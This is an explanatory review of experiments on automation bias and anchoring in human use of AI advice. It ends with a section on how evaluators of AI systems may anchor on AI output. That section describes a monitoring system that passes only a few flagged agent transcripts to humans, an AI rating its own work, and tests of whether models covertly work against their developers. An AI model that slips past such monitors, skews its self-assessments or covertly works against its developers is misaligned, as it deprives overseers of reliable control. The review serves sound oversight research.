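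We can't infer from this that judges would move as far toward a false risk score. The workers had a paragraph about each defendant and little at stake beyond a two-dollar bonus for accuracy, while a judge may have a file, two lawyers and the defendant in front of her. The workers also rated risk on nearly the same scale as the displayed score, so they could copy the number or adjust it slightly. A judge has to turn the score into a bail decision or a prison term, and an anchor may have less effect when the answer is in different units, as in the experiment with the giraffe and the grand pianos.

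The differences don't all favor judges, since even demands they knew to be random affected their sentences. Judges are also used to relying on other people's recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a 1975 observational study found that judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor. To measure what legal expertise adds, an experiment would have to give judges and laypeople the same files with the same altered scores.

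### Jurors choosing between a judge and an AI

In Japan, members of the public sit with professional judges and help decide sentences. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) tested whether people in that role would give more weight to a judge or to an AI. In two online experiments, 3,466 people read about a murder and chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). They learned that an experienced judge favored one outcome and an AI trained on case law favored the other.

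Some participants read a version that invited sympathy, such as one in which a woman had killed her violent husband. Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected these participants to side with the judge, on the theory that an AI can't understand suffering. The facts of the case mattered much more. The average answer was 3.43 with mitigating circumstances and 5.20 without them in the first experiment, and 3.64 and 5.98 in the second.

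The result is some evidence against algorithm aversion among laypeople, at least when the alternative is a judge. It doesn't measure anchoring, because the judge and the AI always disagreed and no group decided without advice. Two equally strong influences would have canceled out, producing the same averages as if everyone had ignored both. The researchers excluded about half of the participants for failing an attention check, which left 787 in the first experiment and 860 in the second.

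The results differed slightly in an earlier Japanese experiment by Hayashi and colleagues, as described by Watamura and colleagues. Laypeople acting as jurors in a robbery and murder case moved toward sentences requested by both human experts and an AI. They gave the human experts more weight when they wanted a heavier sentence, perhaps because the seriousness of the decision made them favor a human.

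### Lawyers and invented citations

Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and dates, and some lawyers have cited these decisions in court filings. Stanford HAI's *Law Enforcement and Justice* reports that judges have raised fines in response to a flood of such citations. Like medical case reports, these sanctions show that an error can happen, in this case that trained, licensed lawyers can accept false output and put their names to it.

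Court records don't show how often lawyers miss cases invented by a language model. To work that out, we would need to know how many documents lawyers prepared with a model, how many of those contained an invented case, and how many invented cases the lawyers caught before filing. Those they caught leave no public record. We also can't compare lawyers with laypeople by counting sanctions, because lawyers file far more documents and judges may hold them to a stricter standard than people who represent themselves.

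The errors also differ from those of a judge who follows a misleading risk score, because the judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. A lawyer can usually find out whether a case exists by searching a legal database for a few minutes. Accepting an invented citation therefore suggests automation bias more than anchoring or a lack of legal skill, since the lawyer had the expertise to catch the mistake but apparently didn't use it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI, hopes that larger fines will make law firms more attentive.

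## Experiments on conditions that reduce anchoring

Organizations can change how reviewers work with an AI system, for example by making them answer before they see its advice or by warning them about its mistakes. Several such measures make people follow wrong advice less often, but decisions may still get worse because people may also follow correct advice less often.

### When caution helps

Suppose that in yes/no cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's, people switch to the AI's answer 60 percent of the time when it is right and 40 percent when it is wrong. A crude intervention lowers both rates by 20 points, to 40 and 20 percent. A better one lowers only the rate of switching to wrong answers, to 20 percent.

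| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | Correct final answers, no measure | Crude measure | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 72% | 76% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 48% | 64% |

The crude measure reduces switching to right and wrong AI answers equally, leaving the gap between the two rates at 20 points, so it helps only if the AI is wrong in most disagreements. If the AI is right in 80 percent of disagreements, a measure helps only if it reduces switching to wrong answers by more than four points for every one-point reduction in switching to right answers.

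Planted errors can make the crude measure look good. Suppose a physician alone is right in 70 percent of cases and an AI in 90 percent, with independent errors. When they disagree, the AI will be right about 79 percent of the time. If experimenters plant errors in half of the AI's recommendations, that share falls to 30 percent. The crude measure would then raise accuracy in these disagreements by 8 percentage points in the experiment but lower it by about 12 in practice.

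### Recording one's own judgment first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) varied when 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, saw AI advice. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI system gave a verdict and a confidence score for every finding. One group saw the verdicts together with the X-ray. The other recorded provisional answers, clicked a button to reveal the verdicts, and could then revise their answers.

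The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's verdict agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, so answering first did not clearly help them tell its correct verdicts from its mistakes. They rarely revised a provisional answer when the AI contradicted it, and they found its advice less useful. The AI outperformed the radiologists, but those who saw its verdicts immediately gained only slightly from following them because they also followed its mistakes.

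Answering first took no extra time, but radiologists who did so were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, even though disagreement is a good reason to ask for one.

Anchoring was minimal for findings that were critical or life-threatening to the animal. Specialists may check those findings carefully whatever the AI says. If so, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation helps least with the findings where mistakes are most serious. The correct answers in this experiment were also debatable, because the researchers deliberately chose X-rays on which other radiologists had disagreed, and counted a finding as present if at least half of those radiologists had reported it.

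All the participants were specialists, so the experiment can't show whether the order matters more for novices. Results with laypeople are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own that found no difference and one by Green and Chen in which recording a prediction first slightly improved performance. Like the specialists, the physicians in Xu's later skin-diagnosis experiment deferred more to the AI when its answer came first.

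The main weakness of this measure is that people may cling to their first answer. *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which people recruited at South Korean universities rated companies' credit. They made an estimate, saw advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were, and could then revise their estimate.

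When the advice was far from their own estimate, participants were more likely to revise, but they moved a smaller share of the distance. For example, someone might move 5 points toward advice 10 points away, but only 12 points toward advice 40 points away. Their first estimate had become an anchor, and they relied on it less if they also saw the company's credit score from the previous year. This fits the earlier evidence that anchoring weakens when people have several numbers to consider.

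Fogliato and colleagues also cite research linking reversed decisions to more regret, even when the reversal improves the outcome. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. Experts may be especially reluctant to revise because they have more reason to trust their first answer. Recording an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation therefore makes most sense where the reviewer is usually right when she and the AI disagree.

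### Making people stop and think

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways to make people think before they accept advice. The researchers showed 199 Mechanical Turk workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them.

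One group had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestions. Another had to wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. A third saw the suggestions only after clicking a button. The researchers compared these groups with people who saw the suggestions and explanations immediately, and with people who had no AI.

The forcing functions reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Participants still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have chosen better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an organization might struggle to keep those designs in use.

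A drop in over-reliance doesn't by itself show that people have become better at telling correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones. In a summary of research on forcing functions, Fogliato and colleagues say that these interventions improved performance and reduced reliance on AI but slowed decisions. Performance could have improved because people became better at judging the recommendations, or because the AI was often wrong when people disagreed with it.

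The forcing functions helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. The experiment did not test expertise, which is a different trait. Buçinca and colleagues chose nutrition partly because judges and clinicians are hard to recruit. They cite evidence from medicine that checklists and pauses during diagnosis improve accuracy more than teaching physicians about biases beforehand. That evidence concerns diagnosis in general, but it is consistent with the Lahore trial, in which 20 hours of AI literacy training did not fully protect physicians from planted errors.

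The Lahore physicians also had to decide whether to consult ChatGPT, much like the participants who had to click a button, but its errors still lowered their scores. More time may not be enough either. The pathologists in Rosbach's study relied on the AI less without a countdown, but they made just as many negative consultations.

### Warning people about AI errors

A warning is easier to introduce than a new workflow. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with laypeople. Participants played clinicians who classified fictitious tissue samples by judging whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly. It was wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 split between the two colors.

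| Errors on the ten samples the AI got wrong | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| Experiment 2: AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | about 30% | Not tested |
| Experiment 3: same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The first two experiments suggest that a single sentence can prevent a good share of errors. But the third repeated the second's warning with new participants and found no significant benefit while the AI was on. A warning that works in one experiment and hardly at all in the next is a weak safeguard. (The warning modeled on Wisconsin's made no significant difference in the COMPAS experiment either.)

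In the first experiment, another group read that 80 percent of the recommendations were correct, and made errors on 20 percent of the ten samples. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasize the AI's errors than its accuracy. But the difference between 13 and 20 percent could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the wording matters.

Participants in the third experiment also kept making the AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off. Those who had used it without a warning misclassified 24 percent of the samples of that type, compared with 15 percent for those who had seen the warning and 6 percent for those who had never used the AI. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was again not statistically significant.

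Where the warnings worked, they appear to have helped people tell the AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice, because people made hardly any more errors on the samples the AI got right. But the task was so easy that people lost little by ignoring the AI. Working without it, they made errors on only 13 percent of the hardest samples the AI would have got right. On a task where people need the advice, the same warning could lead to more errors when the AI is right.

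These results bear on expertise, although no professionals took part, because everyone had passed a practice test. People without AI classified 96 percent of the ten samples correctly. When the AI gave wrong advice, people who had learned the same rule misclassified about a third of the samples. More than 80 percent of the assisted participants said they had noticed AI errors, and they put its error rate at about 20 percent, close to the true 17 percent. They had the skill to catch the mistakes and knew the system made some, but like the lawyers who filed invented citations, they often failed to use that skill. Professionals with more at stake might check more carefully than people paid about £1.30 for the task.

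### Explaining the advice

Unlike a general warning, an explanation might help people identify a wrong recommendation by exposing a flaw in its reasoning. We can look for this effect in Spitzer's experiment by comparing how often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when the diagnosis and explanation were both right with how often they did so when both were wrong.

| Format of GPT-4's output | Followed when both were right | Followed when both were wrong | Difference |
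|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis, little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% | 59.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% | 60.4 points |
| List of five, short justifications | 87.7% | 80.0% | 7.7 points |

Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to discrimination on this measure, and discrimination was much worse with the lists. The comparison is rough because GPT-4's errors differed between formats.

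Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped because radiologists could check it. But when the model's diagnosis was right and its explanation was wrong, radiologists still gave the model's diagnosis 94.0 percent of the time. Either they didn't notice the bad reasoning, or they already knew the diagnosis and didn't need the explanation.

Specialization made little difference to the overall benefit. On cases in their own subspecialty, radiologists shown GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 13.0 points more accurate than those without AI. For all radiologists on all cases, the gain was 12.2 points. These figures include cases where GPT-4 was right and cases where it was wrong, so specialists may still have been better at rejecting its errors.

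Other experiments give little reason to expect explanations to solve the problem. Written reasoning made the tutors in Chen's study more willing to accept both right and wrong labels, and heatmaps did little to help the clinicians in Jabbour's. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly affect the joint performance of people and AI. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of checking its content.

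### Rating each recommendation

A reliability signal shows how likely a particular recommendation is to be right, so people don't have to work it out from an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 follow-up to the Lahore trial, reports a test in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors.

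Physicians in the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a colored light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the rating was the average confidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 expressed in the recommendation. The light was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above, and green only if all three models were completely confident.

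The treatment group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point loss that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the lights together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

We also can't tell from the average whether the physicians got better at telling right advice from wrong. They could have scored 15 points higher on the three cases with wrong advice and the same on the others, or 20 points higher with wrong advice and 5 points lower with right advice. Because half of the recommendations were wrong, becoming more suspicious of all advice would probably have raised their scores too.

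Such a signal can in principle help physicians tell right recommendations from wrong ones because it differs from case to case. How they should respond to it depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose the light is red for 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 20 percent of right ones. In an experiment where half the recommendations are wrong, 80 percent of the red lights mark an error. If only one recommendation in ten is wrong, 31 percent do, and a physician who rejected every red recommendation would mostly reject good advice. The light would still help her choose which recommendations to check, because only about 3 percent of those without a red light would be wrong.

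The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the models to detect. The researchers added them to ChatGPT's output, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. When a model makes a mistake of its own, other models with similar training may make it too and rate the wrong answer highly. A physician who had learned to rely on the lights might then check less carefully than one who had never seen them.

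The researchers planned to test whether the signals worked differently for more experienced physicians, but the abstract gives only the overall result. Experience could plausibly matter a good deal, because a specialist who sees a red light can look for the mistake and correct the diagnosis, while a beginner may learn only that the diagnosis might be wrong.

### Withholding advice

An AI system can also withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low. The personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people respond to a system that sometimes withholds advice. The analysis covered 455 people who each made eight decisions. One group received no advice on two of the middle four decisions, while the other received advice on all eight. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received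 advice.

| Switched to the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest self-rated expertise (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice made self-rated experts more willing to accept it later. Everyone else became slightly less willing, but that decline could be due to chance. The effect depended on how expert people thought they were; their accuracy before seeing advice did not predict it. Real specialists might therefore respond this way because of how they see themselves, regardless of their skill.

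The self-rated experts also found the advice less tiring when the AI sometimes withheld it. Wolczynski and colleagues think this explains why the experts accepted more of it, but in their analysis, reduced effort accounts for only about 2 points of the 15-point increase.

The experiment found more compliance among self-rated experts, and an exploratory analysis suggests that this made their final answers more accurate. It can't show that they became better at telling good advice from bad, because all of the advice was sound. The same limitation applies to the auditors who gave AI-supported advice more weight after writing about their strengths. The system also withheld advice at random, so participants couldn't benefit from an AI that withholds advice when it is likely to be wrong.

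That benefit could be substantial. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases and withholds advice on the 20 it is least sure about, where it would have been right only half the time. Its advice is then right on 70 of the remaining 80 cases, or about 88 percent, so people have better reason to follow it. On the withheld cases, a specialist who is right 70 percent of the time will do better than the AI would have, while a layperson who is right 40 percent of the time will do worse.

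Withholding advice only works if people can tell this apart from a reassuring result. The finance system displayed the message "No advice available". An unmarked mammogram, as in Taib's experiment, is more ambiguous. If a system leaves an image unmarked because its result is uncertain, a radiologist may conclude that the breast is healthy.

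## Evidence about officials and evaluators who approve AI systems

Officials who approve wider authority for an AI system decide that it may do more without a person checking each step. In the closest experiments with officials, civil servants received predictions about teachers, and police officers received predictions about crime. These officials weren't judging an AI system, so applying the results to people who are requires some inference.

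### Who approves wider authority

An AI system's developer usually decides what the system may do. Outside evaluators test the system, and the developer considers their findings when deciding whether to release it, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The developer's safety committee or board may also review the decision, and in some fields, such as medical devices, a regulator must authorize the product.

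In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The promise is voluntary, and the document indicated that the government would not regulate for now.

An evaluator might anchor on AI output while testing a system, and an executive or regulator might later anchor on the evaluator's report. Neither has very solid tests to rely on. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test's settings.

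### Civil servants and police officers

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc) reports three experiments, each with 605 to 1,345 participants. In the first two, members of the public saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others read that a human expert had.

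The researchers found no automation bias, but as in other label experiments, the prediction may have influenced both groups equally. Participants could also see the contradicting evidence, which made a bad prediction easier to reject.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. The paper's first version, Alon-Barkat (2021), reports that people tended to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

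An average can hide this kind of selective acceptance. Suppose half of the predictions fit a stereotype, and an official follows 70 percent of those and 30 percent of the others. The official follows half of all predictions, the same share as someone who ignores the stereotype and follows half of each kind.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective acceptance. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and bias in algorithms. Professional experience or a reluctance to give embarrassing answers in a survey could also explain the result. Nobody ran the same test on civil servants before the scandal, so we can't separate these explanations.

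Police officers were more selective, trusting and following recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested 124 Dutch officers with a realistic mock predictive policing system. Explanations had no detectable effect on the officers' trust, but with about 62 officers on each side of the comparison, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

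The officers may have agreed with these recommendations from the start, but they also trusted them more. That could cause trouble later, because people who judge a system by how often its output matches their own views won't discover the mistakes that both they and the system make. An evaluator who already believes that a model is safe might similarly accept an AI-written assessment that supports this belief and look for flaws only in one that contradicts it.

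### Knowledge of AI in security decisions

The members of the public who identified aircraft in the West Point comparison came from a larger survey. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries to see how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it in national security decisions.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

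Horowitz (2026), writing about nuclear strategy, expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The survey suggests that the bias could first become more common, as people who know nothing about AI learn a little. But the survey compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone as they learned.

Professional AI evaluators are presumably at the knowledgeable end of the curve. AI literacy is also part of their domain expertise, whereas a radiologist can be excellent at her job without it. AI literacy might therefore protect evaluators better than it protected the survey's respondents, because knowing about AI didn't help the respondents recognize the shape of a wing.

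Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Their cases involve Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defense. People who approve AI systems have more opportunity to use what they know, because they usually have days or weeks to decide, whereas drivers, pilots and air defense crews may have only seconds to overrule a machine.

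### How an approver's task differs from a radiologist's

Much of the evidence on specialists comes from medicine, and approving an AI system differs from reading a scan in several ways. We can only infer how these differences would change the results.

Experience should protect people who approve AI systems from anchoring less than it protects radiologists, because approvers get less feedback. A radiologist reads thousands of images and can learn from later biopsies. An approver makes far fewer decisions, and a bad one may do no visible harm for years. Suppose each decision has a 5 percent chance of causing a serious incident if the approver is careless, and a 1 percent chance if the approver is careful. After ten decisions, the careless approver still has about a 60 percent chance of a clean record, compared with about 90 percent for the careful one, so a clean record is weak evidence of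 good judgment.

The right answer is also harder to establish. One question for approvers is how much AI has sped up a company's research, because faster progress leaves less time to find dangers. Specialists gave quite different answers to that question in 2026.

| Estimate | Speed of progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
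| Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic | about 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) |

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, still called its estimate very uncertain after investigating Anthropic for 11 weeks. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included unreleased models.

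Anchoring seems to be weaker when professionals have a clear rule or a narrow range of plausible answers. An evaluator who considers anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible has no obvious reason to reject an AI system's figure of 1.5 or 2.5. We should therefore expect people who approve AI systems to anchor more than radiologists reading a typical scan.

Approvers may also be less skilled than the AI at parts of the task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code as of May 2026. An evaluator might be better than Claude at designing a safety test but worse at finding a flaw in 50,000 lines of code. Experts' advantage shrinks as AI improves, so she would have good reason to defer more to Claude on the code, and she would be less likely to notice its mistakes there.

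The adviser's interests also differ. A company that sells mammography software gains nothing when the software wrongly reports that a particular woman is healthy, but a company seeking more authority for its model has a stake in the approver's decision and supplies much of the evidence. In this respect, the approver is more like an auditor examining a client's figures.

The earlier rule for weighing advice assumes that neither source tends to err in a particular direction. Suppose the true risk of a serious incident is 10 percent, an evaluator estimates it correctly, and the company estimates it at 4 percent. If she weights both estimates equally, she will arrive at 7 percent. Approvers who recognize the company's interest may discount its analysis, which could reduce anchoring. But they could also reject sound evidence, much as the national security forecasters discounted advice from every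 source.

### AI ratings in the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, called "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

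Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so an executive or regulator who used the index to decide how much authority to give Claude would be relying partly on Claude's assessment of its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

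Modest rating errors could change the estimate of how much work Claude led. Suppose Claude led 20 percent of tasks, and the models misclassified one in ten of those and one in ten of the rest. They would correctly count 18 percent of all tasks as led by Claude and wrongly add another 8 percent, for a total of 26 percent.

Constant errors of this size can't explain the rise, because they would have put the index at about 10 percent in February even if Claude had led nothing. But errors may have become more common as more tasks came close to the boundary between AL3, where AI collaborates with people, and AL4.

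The reported checks don't settle the question. According to Raj, Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor key metrics. METR found that people still did most of the research with AI assistance. This is consistent with the absence of fully autonomous work but doesn't test the 26 percent figure. A more direct check would have people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the models' ratings. With 400 tasks, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

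Automated systems also determine what human reviewers see. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company's monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work a week and sent about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people. If the system ranks a dangerous transcript too low, an expert reviewer may never see it. An AI system can similarly fail to mark a cancer, but the radiologist still has the whole image to examine.

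### What specialists catch and what they may accept

Specialists have found technical weaknesses in the case for an AI system's safety. METR (2026) reviewed the section on the dangers of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, much of the evidence came from a survey of 16 employees. With so few people, one changed answer moves a percentage by about six points.

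A layperson might have questioned the size of the survey, but METR's other objections require knowledge of the field. METR objected that people give poorly calibrated answers to questions of this kind, and that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR's investigators also considered these estimates very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

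Specialists disagree about how individual speed affects overall progress. Anthropic claimed that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interprets this as roughly a fortyfold speedup in researchers' work and guesses that a fivefold speedup would be enough.

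These examples show that specialists can find important faults, but not how often they do, because the faults they miss don't appear in their reviews. The specialists were also mostly criticizing surveys and arguments by people, so we don't know whether they would have been as critical of a confident AI assessment.

Evaluators can depend on AI even when they are studying an AI company. In a note, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates from Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The note discloses that the math was "checked by Claude but not a second human" and that others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion.

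Using Claude may have been sensible, since a model can be good at finding algebra mistakes. The disclosure also lets readers decide how much to trust the check. But if the author took Claude's approval as a reason not to ask a colleague, any error Claude missed would probably have gone uncorrected.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

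Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Even a technically skilled evaluator with such ties might accept favorable evidence too readily.

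In October, Anthropic also let in six METR employees. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, although the company can require them to remove information in narrow, agreed categories. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments.

In METR's earlier investigation of Anthropic's research speed, which was separate from this arrangement, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the evidence was commercially sensitive and could have helped others go faster. A regulator who reads the report sees an estimate that research is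 about twice as fast as before, without much of the evidence needed to question it.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, partly to test whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

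The reported terms cover access and publication, but not whether evaluators will form judgments without AI help. METR says AI companies have given it access and tokens (units of model use), which it uses for "evaluations, research, and engineering". So its evaluators will probably use AI for at least some of their work.

Evaluators examining the work of 30,000 agents would find it impractical to avoid AI, but they could use it to search the transcripts and still record their own estimate of the risk before seeing the AI's. Comparing their first and final estimates would then show how the AI influenced them. Recording an estimate first might not make the final one more accurate, because people who answer first also tend to reject more correct advice.
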